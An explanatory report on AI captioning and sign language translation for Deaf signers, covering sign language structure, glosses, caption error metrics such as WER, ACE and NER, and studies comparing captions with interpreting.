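# AI captioning and sign language translation for Deaf signers: what evaluations measure and what they miss

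## Sign languages and the three kinds of tool

Sign languages are natural languages that people produce with the hands, face and upper body and perceive by sight. They developed in deaf communities, and the United Nations describes them as full languages, structurally distinct from spoken ones. Three kinds of software convert between signing, speech and writing. Automatic captions turn speech into text in the same spoken language. Sign-to-text systems translate video of signing into written text. Text-to-sign systems generate signing from text, as an avatar, a moving skeleton or a synthetic video of a person.

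All three depend on writing, and hardly anybody writes a sign language. That is the difficulty for Deaf signers, meaning deaf people whose main or preferred language is a sign language. (The capital D marks membership of a signing community; some researchers now write "deaf" throughout.)

### Separate languages

Nobody has an exact count of sign languages. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions* puts the number of national sign languages at more than 200, of which only 40% have legal recognition, while the United Nations cites the same federation for a figure of more than 300. *A Scoping Review of Literacy Interventions Using Signed Languages* gives a range of 150 to 300, depending on how the languages are classified and documented. The language catalogue Ethnologue lists about 150 at most, because it includes only well-documented ones.

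Countries that share a spoken language do not necessarily share a sign language. The United States and Britain both use English, yet Americans who know American Sign Language (ASL) may not understand British Sign Language (BSL), according to the NIDCD, the deafness institute of the US National Institutes of Health. ASL seems to have arisen more than 200 years ago from a mixture of local sign languages and French Sign Language, and it has its own rules for forming and ordering words. ASL signers also spell with one hand, while BSL signers use two, according to *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages* (2022).

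### A tricycle passes a truck

Suppose a signer wants to say that a tricycle went past a truck. The standard pattern in ASL, BSL, German Sign Language and several other sign languages puts the larger background object first (Loos, German and Meier, 2022, *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*). The signer makes the sign for "truck", then shapes one hand to stand for a vehicle and places it at a point in front of the body. That hand stays there while the other makes the sign for "tricycle", takes on a shape that stands for the tricycle, and moves past the first hand.

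The hands that stand for the truck and the tricycle form what linguists call classifier constructions. The handshape shows what kind of thing the signer is talking about (a flat hand can represent a vehicle), and the hand's position and movement show where the thing is and what it does. The signer builds "tricycle passing close on the left of a truck" on the spot, since no dictionary lists it as a sign, and the viewer sees the path, the side and the distance.

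In many sign languages, raising the eyebrows while making the same hand movements turns the statement into a question, "Did the tricycle pass the truck?" A headshake can turn it into a denial, even with no sign for "not". These are non-manual markers, movements of the face, head and torso that carry grammar or meaning. The signer can also slow the moving hand to show that the tricycle went by slowly, where English would add a word. To name the rider, the signer would probably use fingerspelling, spelling a written word letter by letter with the hands.

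Controlled studies of animated signing suggest that non-manual markers are part of the message, though an outsider can easily mistake them for added expressiveness. *Helping Domain Experts Build Speech Translation Systems* (2015) reports that viewers understood less and rated the animations lower when researchers removed the non-manual information. Signers can also add a word by mouthing it. Loos and colleagues give the example of a German signer who makes the sign GUT ("good") while mouthing *alles* ("all"), which together mean "all is good".

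Signers use many articulators at once. In one study that Loos and colleagues review, adult native signers of BSL used five to seven simultaneously (counting each hand, the body, the eyebrows, the eyes, the mouth and the head) much more often than intermediate learners, who tended to use one to three. This layering offsets the slowness of the hands. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021) repeats a 1972 finding that an ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, yet the two languages convey information at similar rates.

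Signers do not always hold the first object in place as they do in the truck example. In a small study of Turkish Sign Language, signers showed both objects at once in only 20% of descriptions of movement and 1.4% of descriptions of things standing still. A similar study of German Sign Language found 7%. Often the signers placed the first object, dropped the hand, and relied on the viewer to remember the spot. This is hardly easier for a machine, which must still treat that empty spot as the truck.

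### What a gloss leaves out

To refer to signs in writing, linguists use glosses, which are labels for single signs, usually capitalised words from the surrounding spoken language. A bare gloss of the example might read TRUCK TRICYCLE PASS. This keeps the two objects and the general event but omits the truck's position, the side on which the tricycle passed, the tricycle's speed, and everything on the signer's face. The gloss would be the same for the statement, the question and the denial.

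*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Swiss German Sign Language sentence whose glosses translate into English as CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING. The sentence means "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching," but someone who read the glosses as broken English could easily think the signer was asking a question.

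Some of the loss comes from the labels. *Including Facial Expressions in Contextual Embeddings for Sign Language Generation* (2022) explains that ASL has one main sign for "large", glossed BIG, which signers vary to convey differences that English expresses with "large", "huge" or "humongous". The gloss is BIG in every case. Labels can also merge unrelated signs. In *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) found that WLASL, a collection of ASL videos for training recognition software, uses the label PRESENT for both the sign meaning a gift and the sign meaning the current time. It also has two labels, DORM and DORMITORY, for the same sign.

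A good deal of signing has no obvious label. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs with a fixed, dictionary-like form may make up less than 60% of what people sign. Much of the rest is pointing and depicting, like the hand that moves past the truck.

Müller and colleagues call the information loss "inherent and irrecoverable". This seems right for a system that receives only glosses, because no later step can restore a raised eyebrow that nobody wrote down. Desai and colleagues, who are all deaf or hard of hearing, are a little less critical of the glosses themselves. Linguists often print glosses beside the video or a drawing to help readers who do not know the language, and conventions vary with the purpose of the project. Desai and colleagues object to software research that treats the gloss as though it were the translation.

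### Why signers write in another language

Glosses are a tool for linguists, and Deaf people do not generally read or write them in daily life. There are scripts for signing, such as SignWriting, and notation systems for researchers, such as HamNoSys, but none is widely used in everyday life. Most sign languages have no commonly used written form, as Desai and colleagues note, and signers often learn to read and write in another language.

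Part of the reason is probably that signing is harder to write down than speech. Speech sounds come more or less one after another, so an alphabet can record them in sequence. A script for signing has to record two hands, a face and the use of space at the same moment, which makes it slow to write and demanding to read. A signer who learns such a script alone also gains little, because banks, schools and employers write in the national spoken language, which the signer has to read and write anyway.

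Deaf adults vary a great deal in how well they read the language that captions are written in. For many signers it is a second language, which they may never have heard and whose grammar differs from that of the sign language they think and talk in.

### Three tools and who handles the text

The three tools put the burden of written language in different places.

| Tool | Who gives the input | Who receives the output | Who must handle written language |
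|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic captions | A person speaking | The signer, reading | The signer |
| Sign-to-text | The signer, on video | A reader who may not sign | The reader, and the signer who checks the text |
| Text-to-sign | A person or organisation with a written text | The signer, watching | The writer |

Captions involve no translation. Speech recognition software turns spoken English into written English, so even with perfect captions an ASL user still has to read English. *Understanding SC 1.2.6*, part of the accessibility guidance from the web standards body W3C, explains that caption text is often a second language for people fluent in a sign language, and that an interpreter's signing can carry intonation and emotion that captions do not. W3C's *Sign Languages* adds that some viewers want signing and captions together, so preferring one need not mean rejecting the other.

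Sign-to-text tools let signers use the language that comes easiest to them instead of writing in a second language, and they give the hearing person text in a familiar language. But if the software misreads a sign, it may produce a fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning. Only the signer knows the intended meaning, so the signer has to catch the mistake by reading the English.

Text-to-sign tools do not require the signer to read, but the sender may be unable to check the translation. A railway company that feeds its announcements into a signing avatar probably has nobody in that office who can tell whether the avatar is signing well, and the passenger on the platform cannot see the original text. Neither may notice an error, unless the signing is odd enough to make the passenger suspicious.

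No single tool is enough for a conversation, because each works in only one direction. A signer who uses sign-to-text to ask a pharmacist a question must get the answer through captions, which again require reading, or through generated signing.

### Deaf signers and the wider population

Much research on these tools, especially captions, recruits people who are Deaf or hard of hearing (DHH). This group is far larger than the group of Deaf signers, and most people in it do not sign.

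The World Federation of the Deaf estimates that more than 70 million people belong to signing deaf communities, though it acknowledges that no official count exists. The World Health Organization estimates that about 430 million people have hearing loss that calls for rehabilitation. In the United Kingdom, RNID's *Prevalence of deafness and hearing loss* reports that over 18 million adults are deaf or have hearing loss or tinnitus, and almost 80% of people over 70 have some hearing loss. Most of these people grew up hearing and speaking English, and still do.

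Estimates of how many Americans are deaf or hard of hearing depend heavily on the definition. An older survey, reported in *How many deaf people are there in the United States?* (2006), found nearly 10 million hard-of-hearing people and close to 1 million functionally deaf people, with more than half of the combined group aged 65 or over. *Availability and Readability of Emergency Preparedness Materials* gives a figure of 48 million, which includes late-deafened people, deafblind people and deaf people whose native language is spoken English. Char and McKee (2024), in *Understanding the Health Care Needs of the Deaf Community Through Medical Interpreters*, count roughly 500,000 Deaf users of ASL, which is about 5% of the smaller total and 1% of the larger.

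A finding about "DHH users" can therefore be true but weak evidence about signers. In a caption trial, most of the participants might have lost their hearing in middle age. They would read captions in their first language, and many could use their remaining hearing to correct a wrong word. A Deaf signer in the same trial would read a second language, possibly with no sound to check it against. If the researchers reported only an average, readers couldn't tell how well the captions worked for the signer. The way a study collects answers can also obscure signers' results. *Deaf Sign Language Users, Health Inequities, and Public Health* warns that questionnaires in written English may be inadequate for many people deaf since childhood.

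Signers also differ in when they learned to sign. Around nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may know no sign language when the child is born. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (2019) reports that most deaf signers consequently learn to sign in late childhood or adulthood. It links this to lower fluency and calls for software that can handle the variety. Desai and colleagues are wary of the word "fluency" here. They argue that late learners make up a large part of the community, and that a dataset limited to people who signed from early childhood excludes the others as future users. Testing a tool with signers who grew up in Deaf families therefore does not establish how it will work for someone who learned to sign at nineteen.

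### From video to text

A sign-to-text system has to reduce video to numbers. Some systems run a neural network on the images themselves. Others first run a pose estimator, a program that locates points on the body, face and hands in each frame, and pass on only the coordinates, called pose landmarks. Desai and colleagues reviewed 101 papers from 2021 to 2023, of which 59 used video or images and 34 used pose (a few used more than one kind of input).

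Landmarks help protect signers' privacy. The Boston University Deaf Center's *Who Gets a Say in Sign Language AI?* observes that video of signing shows a person's face and body and often their home, and that nobody can remove identity from it the way they can remove a name from a form. With landmarks, a developer can discard the images immediately, as Google DeepMind does in SL2T, the system introduced in *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026). Landmarks also make it harder for a model to rely on the appearance of the particular people in its training data.

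The drawback is that information the pose estimator misses never reaches the translation model. Developers trained the common estimators on videos of actions and gestures, where handshapes are much coarser than in signing. Some researchers then remove some of the tracked points to save computation, and at least one team recommended a reduced set that leaves out facial expression. A system using that set could follow the signer's account of the tricycle passing the truck quite accurately but could not detect a question marked only by facial expression.

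A gloss-based translation system first turns the video into a line of glosses, then turns the glosses into a sentence using methods engineers had already developed for translating between written languages. Half of the papers in the review by Desai and colleagues used glosses, either as the end product or as an intermediate step. This two-stage approach is convenient, but expert annotators must label the training videos sign by sign, which is slow and expensive, and any information the glosses omit is lost before the second stage.

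Developers train gloss-free systems without gloss labels, using stretches of signing paired with whole written sentences, often subtitles, so that the model learns to translate movement directly into text. One common technique, contrastive learning, brings the model's internal representation of a signed sentence close to that of the matching written one. Many recent systems add a large language model to make the output more fluent. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues rightly count this as progress, but fluent English also makes mistranslations harder to spot.

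Both designs have trouble using context from earlier signing. Once signers have introduced a person or thing, they usually refer back to it by pointing at the place in space they gave it. The systems in all 14 gloss-translation papers that Müller and colleagues examined translated one sentence at a time, so they could not tell what a signer was pointing to if the place had been set up in an earlier sentence. Newer systems still handle only short stretches of signing because video takes so much memory and computing power.

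Text-to-sign systems face these difficulties in reverse. Early ones joined recorded fragments of movement, which looked jerky. Later ones either converted text to glosses and then to poses, losing the information that glosses leave out, or went straight from text to poses and tended to produce weak, under-articulated movement. Newer models generate smoother motion and more lifelike figures, but they can still make grammatical errors, such as putting the eyebrows in the wrong position.

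To tell whether a change has improved a system, developers mostly score its output by comparing it with a reference translation, a text supplied by a human translator or interpreter. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues write that such scores show whether output matches the reference, "but not whether it would be understood or accepted by a deaf user". A signer at a pharmacy counter, for example, needs to understand the pharmacist and be understood.

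## How automatic captions are scored and what Deaf viewers make of the errors

Engineers usually score automatic captions by their word error rate (WER). They start from a correct transcript of the speech, line the captions up against it, and count the words that the software replaced (substitutions, S), dropped (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words the speaker said:

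WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a station announcer says "The train will not stop at York today". Captions that drop "not" and captions that change "at" to "in" both have a WER of 12.5%, because each has one error in eight words. Changing "at" to "in" hardly matters, but dropping "not" could lead a passenger for York to board a train that doesn't stop there.

A program can calculate word error rate (WER) by comparing the captions with a reference transcript, so no one has to judge them. Engineers usually remove punctuation, capitalization and speaker labels first, since careful transcribers may differ over these. Captions that run two people's words together, with no full stop and no names, can therefore score a perfect 0%. WER has no upper limit and can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough spurious words.

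### Scores that weigh the errors

*Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) proposed a score called ACE (Automated-Caption Evaluation) that gives some errors more weight than others. The score draws on research suggesting that many deaf readers build meaning from the main content words and skip words they can predict. An error in an unpredictable word should therefore do the most harm.

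To calculate ACE, a program first estimates how predictable each misrecognised word was. It uses the neighbouring words to list the 20 most likely words for that position. In "The ___ was barking at the mail-man", one word stands out, so a reader could probably work out what was said despite an error. In "The meeting is scheduled on ___", several days are about equally likely. The program records this uncertainty as an entropy score, E, scaled from 0 to 1.

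Next comes the distance in meaning, D, between the spoken word and the word in the caption. "Request" for "requested" gets a low value and "launch" for "college" a high one. A dropped or added word has no partner to compare it with, so the program multiplies the word's length by 0.05 instead. The impact of each error, I, combines the two values:

I = 0.65 × E + 0.35 × D

Kafle and Huenerfauth chose these weights because they best predicted how well 30 DHH people in an earlier experiment had answered questions about flawed captions. The score for a sentence depends on its worst error:

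ACE = (highest I) / (log N − log n)

Here N is the number of words spoken and n is the number of errors. Longer sentences lower the score because they give the reader more context, and additional errors raise it.

In one of their examples, a speaker promises to send information "to the lead recruiter for each of those teams". One caption replaces "lead recruiter" with "relief worker" and "teams" with "chains". Another keeps these words but drops small ones such as "on", "we" and "of". Both captions have a WER of 25%, but the first has an ACE score of 0.65 and the second 0.28 (lower is better).

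ACE works less well on the train to York example. Because "not" has only three letters, dropping it gives a D of 0.15, which adds about 0.05 to the impact. The rest of the impact depends on how predictable that position in the sentence was, and the formula doesn't mark "not" as a word that reverses the meaning. A later version, ACE2, may do better because it uses a neural language model to estimate which words matter. It still works one sentence at a time, and somebody has to match up the sentences by hand.

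Broadcasting regulators have favoured the NER model, which relies on human judgement. Its developers designed it for re-speaking, a method in which a captioner listens to a live programme and repeats the words clearly into speech recognition software. A11y Paradise's *NER Model* gives the formula:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

In this formula, N is the number of words in the captions, E stands for edition errors (words the captioner or software left out or changed), and R stands for recognition errors (words the software got wrong). Trained evaluators grade each error by its effect on the viewer. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* defines an error as minor if it does not affect comprehension, and standard if it confuses viewers or deprives them of information they need. The highest grade is serious, which has a weight of 1, compared with 0.5 for a standard error,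 according to *The Best Accuracy Measurement for Captions Yet* by the captioning company AI-Media.

An evaluator would probably call the loss of "not" serious, because it makes the caption false but the sentence still reads naturally. The caption has seven words left, so its score is (7 − 1) / 7 × 100, or about 86. Changing "at" to "in" would be a minor error at most and would leave the score well above 90.

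The usual NER threshold for good live captions is 98, which allows one serious error in every 50 words, or about three a minute at an ordinary speaking speed. GALMA, a research group that works on live subtitling, lists regulators, broadcasters and subtitling companies that use NER in eight countries, including Britain, Spain and Australia. Canada initially set targets based on WER, but withdrew them in 2016 because live broadcasts could not meet them, and turned to a modified version of NER.

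### Error rates on live speech

The best current speech recognition systems get about 2% of words wrong when someone reads aloud and 5–12% when someone speaks spontaneously, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026). In 2005 the leading systems had error rates of 20–30%.

These figures come from curated test recordings, and live use is harder. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) measured an average WER of 17.2%, or about one word in six, for automatic captions on 70 clips of live American television. The captions came from AppTek, which supplies US broadcasters. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as "thirty" for "30". The WER also varied a good deal, and was only 9.8% for financial programmes.

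An older comparison of commercial services, *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), also found significantly higher error rates for live transcription than for recordings, and accuracy varied widely between vendors, speakers and languages. Noise, overlapping voices and distance from the microphone all make recognition worse. A signer who meets three colleagues around one laptop may face all of these problems at once, and a low error rate on a benchmark does little to predict how well the captions will work there.

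### Whether the scores match what viewers think

The first test of ACE showed that it can distinguish between captions that WER scores the same, but it did not fairly compare the two metrics on ordinary captions. Kafle and Huenerfauth showed 30 DHH participants 45 pairs of captions, with the correct text above each pair, and asked them to rate how useful each caption was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE and only 0.11 with WER (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). However, the two captions in each pair had the same WER, and every caption had a WER between 25% and 30%, so WER had almost no chance to predict the ratings.

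In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison of WER and ACE2. They showed 54 DHH and 17 hearing viewers television clips in two display styles, after removing the delay between speech and captions. WER's correlation with the viewers' ratings was 0.36 for one style and 0.44 for the other, while ACE2's was 0.63 and 0.53, a much smaller advantage than in the earlier comparison.

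Their pilot study with 22 DHH viewers had already given reason to question the ratings. Professional captions with a claimed accuracy of 99% received an average rating of only 5.3 out of 7. For two of the four clips with these captions, half the viewers thought they had noticed errors, but they couldn't check the captions against the audio because the team had removed the sound.

Thompson and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 216 participants and 4,832 ratings. Each participant watched 16 clips and rated the quality of the captions and how much they had understood. Some clips had the original broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, and others had AppTek's automatic captions. The team showed both kinds with and without delay. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the quality ratings when there was no delay.

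| Score | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

All three scores were reasonable guides to the broadcast captions but poor guides to the automatic ones. WER could account for about 47% of the variation (the squared correlation) with broadcast captions and 15% with automatic captions. ACE2 did worst on automatic captions, although its inventors had designed it for them.

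A narrower range of scores can't fully explain why the correlation with ratings was weaker for automatic captions. Their WER did vary less from clip to clip than that of broadcast captions, which tends to weaken a correlation. But their NER scores varied slightly more, and the correlation between NER and the ratings still dropped.

The scores also differed from viewers' judgments of which kind of caption was better. The broadcast captions had an average WER of 33.8%, about twice that of the automatic captions, yet viewers rated the two almost equally when the captions had no delay, at 5.1 and 5.2 out of 7. Live captioners often leave things out, and WER counts every missing word as an error. NER was slightly biased in the other direction. Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the three scores is neutral between human and automatic captions. A regulator who relied on WER would rate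 automatic captions higher, relative to human ones, than viewers do.

This conclusion assumes that viewers' ratings are a good measure of quality. Thompson and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the viewer's own experience should come first, but they acknowledge that rating one's understanding is different from passing a test. The difference matters a great deal for people who cannot hear the programme, because they may not notice that a sentence is missing, and a wrong caption such as "The train will stop at York today" looks correct. In the 2024 study, hearing viewers complained more about errors in the broadcast captions than DHH viewers did, presumably because they could compare the text with the sound. Equal ratings could therefore mean that two sets of captions were equally good, or that their faults were equally hard to notice.

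### Delay, speaker labels, punctuation and names

Delay lowered the ratings more than any difference in accuracy between broadcast and automatic captions. Broadcast captions were 8.5 seconds late on average, and restoring this delay cut their rating from 5.1 to 3.7. A two-second delay cut the rating of automatic captions from 5.2 to 4.8. With these delays, viewers preferred the automatic captions because they arrived sooner.

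Hard-of-hearing participants minded late captions most, and rated late broadcast captions two points lower than synchronised ones. Deaf participants were more tolerant, probably because fewer of them were also listening to the sound. But late captions also lag behind the picture. One participant in the study by Thompson and colleagues described seeing people react or cheer on screen, trying to work out why, and forgetting everything else that had been said.

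Missing speaker labels create a similar problem. A deaf viewer told Arroyo Chavez and colleagues that it was hard having to look up from the captions to see who was talking. Looking up identifies the speaker only if the captions are on time, so late captions without labels are worse than either fault alone would suggest.

Many of the errors that evaluators found in the automatic captions were missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation or wrong descriptions of sounds. Surprisingly, WER predicted the ratings about as well as NER, even though only NER counts these errors. One reason may be that most of the clips lasted less than a minute. Losing track of who is speaking probably matters more in an hour-long meeting.

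When researchers ask people directly about punctuation, they say it is important. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, held three focus groups in Germany with 25 DHH people. On a seven-point scale of importance, participants rated word accuracy 6.2 on average, capitalisation 5.9, punctuation 5.5 and delay 5.4. Capitalisation may have scored high partly because German capitalises all nouns. Opinions on delay varied widely.

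The same participants watched a ten-minute science video in four parts, with WERs of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. They found the captions at 2% and 5% significantly easier to understand than those at 10% and 15%. Readers seem to start struggling between 5% and 10%, which is a concern because the best error rates for automatic captions on spontaneous speech are 5–12%. But each part of the video had a different error rate, and the captions with fewer wrong words also had fewer punctuation and capitalization errors, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of WER. Participants also complained about fast talking in the parts with more errors, although the speaker's pace hardly changed. Mistakes apparently make captions feel faster because the reader has to stop and correct them.

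Kuhn and colleagues also had groups of three hearing volunteers, most of them students, correct automatic captions as they appeared, which reduced the WER from 9.3% to an average of 6.2%. The volunteers lost track of the video while doing this, so the job needs people who are not also trying to follow the talk. Focus group members valued the human effort and were much harsher about automatic captions, which one called "very irritating". Thompson and colleagues suggest that some of this dislike may reflect the poorer software of earlier years.

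Captioning software still has trouble with names, especially those uncommon in English. In one of the television clips, it turned "TikTok" into "tick tock". Anyone who knows how the words sound can correct this at once, but a signer who has been deaf from birth may have no sound to go by and could be puzzled. Many other recognition errors pose the same problem, because software tends to confuse words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". None of these studies tested whether such errors confuse signers more than other viewers, though it seems likely.

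There is less evidence on technical terms. Kuhn and colleagues note that specialised vocabulary lowers recognition accuracy, but neither they nor Thompson and colleagues measured how much a wrong technical term lowers a rating. In WER, an error in a drug's name counts the same as an error in "the".

### When the speaker is deaf

Some Deaf signers also speak, and their hearing colleagues may need captions to follow them. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran recordings of 24 DHH and nine hearing speakers through recognition services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average WER was 5.0% for the hearing speakers and 52.6% for the DHH speakers.

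Unlike the caption studies, this one gives separate results for signers. The WER was 70.2% for people who communicate mainly in sign language, 51.5% for those who use both signing and speech, and 19.7% for those who use only speech. With 24 speakers divided among three groups, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large. WER varied even more with how clearly a person spoke. It was 9.5% for the most intelligible DHH speakers, not far from the hearing group, and 85.9% for the least intelligible. The recordings came from an existing collection, so the question of whether instructions were signed does not apply. The services date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

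Captioning software makes fewer errors on a DHH person's speech after training on that person's voice. In *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025), a hearing partner corrects the captions while a DHH person speaks. The system puts the corrected words into short new sentences, the speaker records them, and the software retrains on the recordings in under a minute. Twelve DHH participants each read five scripts aloud, with retraining after each of the first four. The median WER fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and captions improved for every participant. Participants recorded a median of less than five minutes of speech for the retraining.

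About one word in three was still wrong at the end. Wu and Jain used a small recognition model so they could retrain it quickly, and a larger one would probably have started with a lower error rate. The speech recognition company Voiceitt reports an average WER of only 8% in its own pilot, for deaf users who had trained its system with 200 recordings, according to Speech Technology's *Voiceitt Validates Voice AI for Deaf Users*.

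Wu and Jain's results are limited evidence about signers because participants had to use spoken English, ten of the twelve were hard of hearing, and all of them chose captions when offered a choice of communication support. One described growing anxious in work meetings when the captions failed and wondering whether their pronunciation was to blame. Better recognition of deaf speech does not help the many signers who prefer not to use their voices.

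### How many of the viewers were signers

The studies of caption ratings differ in how much they reveal about signers.

| Study | Signers among the participants | Separate results for signers | Instructions in sign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafle and Huenerfauth | Not stated; 22 of 30 identified as deaf or Deaf | No | Not stated |
| Arroyo Chavez and colleagues | Yes, number not stated | No | Yes, from an experimenter fluent in ASL, for those who preferred it |
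| Kuhn and colleagues | One of the three focus groups | No | Yes, through interpreters |
| Thompson and colleagues | 72% used ASL as a main means of communication | No, only by hearing status and age | Yes, with every question available in ASL |

Thompson and colleagues did the most to include signers. They opened the survey with a practice video in ASL, and all but one of the team are deaf or hard of hearing. About 62 of their participants used ASL and no other signed or spoken language. The team explored whether language affected the ratings, but published detailed results only for hearing status and age. The group they call deaf only partly overlaps with the group of signers, so its tolerance of delay is only indirect evidence about ASL users. Other researchers can apply for access to the participants' background data and could determine whether the finding holds for ASL users.

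A harder gap to fill is that these studies are least likely to have reached the signers who struggle most with written English. In the same survey, 87% of participants rated their English as high and about 77% had at least a bachelor's degree. In the 2024 study, 43 of the 54 DHH viewers rated their reading of English as "very high". Arroyo Chavez and colleagues gave their participants an English test, found that the scores had little to do with how they rated the captions, and concluded that literacy was not a main factor in viewers' judgements. That may be true of confident readers, but a sample with so few weak readers is weak evidence about everyone else.

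All these studies share another limit that better recruitment would not remove, which is that viewers compared captions only with other captions. WER, ACE and NER measure how faithfully the text follows the speech, and the ratings measure how satisfied people are with that text. A broadcaster can conclude from these results that captions two seconds late are better than captions eight seconds late. But none of the teams showed the same clips with an interpreter, so a signer who rated the captions six out of seven might still have understood more, or been happier, watching ASL.

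## Comprehension experiments comparing captions with signing

Researchers can find out whether accurate text gives signers the same access as signing only by presenting the same material in both forms and testing what people understood, and few have done so. Pavani and Leonetti (2026), in *On the Coexistence of Captions and Sign Language as Accessibility Solutions*, searched three databases for educational experiments that compared the combination of captions and signing with either one alone. Only four of the 512 records qualified.

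In these and similar experiments, signing students usually learned about as much from text as from an interpreter, and sometimes more. But most of them could read well enough to follow the text, and in the main classroom experiments the text came from trained operators, not speech recognition software alone.

### Interpreters and live text in the classroom

Much of the evidence comes from *Benefits of Sign Language Interpreting and Text Alternatives* (2006), in which Marschark, Leigh and colleagues describe four experiments that used two kinds of live text. With C-Print, an operator types a condensed version of the speech in abbreviations, software expands these into full words, and students see the text about three seconds later. With CART (Communication Access Real-Time Translation), a stenographer produces an almost word-for-word transcript.

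The team first tested 95 deaf and 32 hearing students at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), which includes a large college for deaf students. Each student watched a 15-minute recorded lecture on soil mechanics or visual perception, with no slides, and then answered 15 multiple-choice questions. The deaf students had a life-sized video of an interpreter, C-Print on a laptop, or both. They averaged 67% with C-Print, 53% with the interpreter and 56% with both, while hearing students averaged 84%. The hearing students had known more about the topics beforehand, but they still scored higher after the team adjusted for this.

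The advantage of text disappeared when the team tested 60 more deaf students at RIT, using lectures with slides. Two experiments in schools found no clear advantage for text either. The table shows average scores straight after the lesson or programme.

| Participants and material | Signing only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 US college students, lecture without slides | 53% | 67% (C-Print) | 56% |
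| 60 US college students, lecture with slides | 74% | 72% (C-Print), 65% (CART) | Not tested |
| 15 Australian pupils aged 12–16, geography lessons | 44% | 40% (C-Print) | 45% |
| 28 Dutch secondary pupils, questions on television news | Not tested | 73% (captions) | 85% |

Among these comparisons, only C-Print's advantage in the lecture without slides was statistically significant. The groups were too small to show that the other conditions were equal. With 20 students in each group, the scores for the lectures with slides are compatible with interpreting being from about 4 points worse than CART to about 22 points better.

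The Australian pupils attended a bilingual school, where a deaf teacher taught them in Auslan (Australian Sign Language) without an interpreter. For the text-only lesson, they sat with their backs to the teacher. The test probably favoured text, because ten of its 25 questions asked pupils to match a word to its meaning. The teacher fingerspelled each new word only once and then used the Auslan sign, whereas pupils who read the lesson would have seen the written word each time. Even so, those who read did no better, and a week later average scores had fallen to between 30% and 34% in all three conditions.

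The Dutch pupils watched a news programme for young people. Those who had an interpreter as well as captions scored higher, but the difference was not significant once the team adjusted for how many of the words they already knew. Teachers had selected pupils who read reasonably well, so the experiment could not show how weaker readers would cope with captions alone.

*Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Students' Memory of Lectures* (Stinson, Elliot and colleagues, 2008) compared C-Print with interpreting for high school and college students. High school students remembered more of a recorded lecture with C-Print, while college students did equally well with either. Stinson's team thought the text had helped the younger students because it was complete, stayed on the screen for a while and came with a printout to study. College students may have had more practice at learning from whatever format they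 were given. Students who read better also remembered more.

In all the studies by Marschark's team that included a hearing group, deaf students who watched an interpreter did not match the hearing students' results. Poor interpreting is unlikely to fully explain the gap. In a separate study, 20 professional interpreters watched interpreted versions of the soil mechanics and visual perception lectures with the sound off and averaged 90% on the test, so a fluent viewer could get the information from the signing. However, ten interpreters who took the test without seeing any lecture averaged 57%, slightly more than the deaf students who had watched one with an interpreter, so the test evidently measured general knowledge as well as learning.

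### Later experiments and everyday information

Later experiments have not settled whether text or signing works better. In *Effects of real-time captioning and sign language interpreting* (2009), Smith-Pethybridge showed 30 college students in Miami three lectures each, one with an interpreter, one with live captions and one with both. Students' gains between pretest and posttest did not differ significantly across the three conditions after accounting for ASL fluency and literacy.

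Whether captions or signing works better may depend on the type of content. Almalhy (2022), in *Effect of video tutorial delivery method on D/HH students’ content comprehension*, gave 54 university students video tutorials with captions, signing or both. According to Pavani and Leonetti, captions worked better than signing for factual knowledge tested immediately. When the tutorials taught students how to do something, signing worked better than captions. That would fit the strength of sign languages in showing movement, though each group had only 18 students. Students who had captions and signing together did worst on both kinds of content.

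Two other experiments found instead that adding captions to signing improved comprehension. Yoon and Kim, whose work Pavani and Leonetti also review, showed an educational video with an interpreter to 62 Korean signers, half of whom also had captions. The group with captions understood more and did not report greater mental effort. *A Comparison of Comprehension Processes in Sign Language Interpreter Videos* (Debevc, Milošević and Kožuh, 2015) tested 51 sign language users on everyday topics such as the weather, shopping and hiking. Adding captions to the interpreter raised comprehension by 24% among deaf viewers and 42% among hard-of-hearing viewers, with the clearest gains for hiking and culture.

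Neither experiment had a captions-only condition, so the results can't show whether viewers needed the signing. Pavani and Leonetti suggest that captions help signers fill gaps in what they understood from the interpreter, especially when a technical term has no established sign and the interpreter has to fingerspell it. A student can also save the text and study it later.

Evidence on health and emergency information is less direct. *Access to information in deaf and hard-of-hearing people* (Gutierrez-Sigut, Lamarche and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 395 people in Britain and Spain, conducted soon after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Most relied on subtitles for news and government information. People who rated themselves weaker readers were less satisfied with the information they got. They made up 52% of those who answered the survey in a sign language, compared with 20% of those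 who answered in writing. The team also checked a few public notices from April 2020 and found that several weekly updates required college-level reading.

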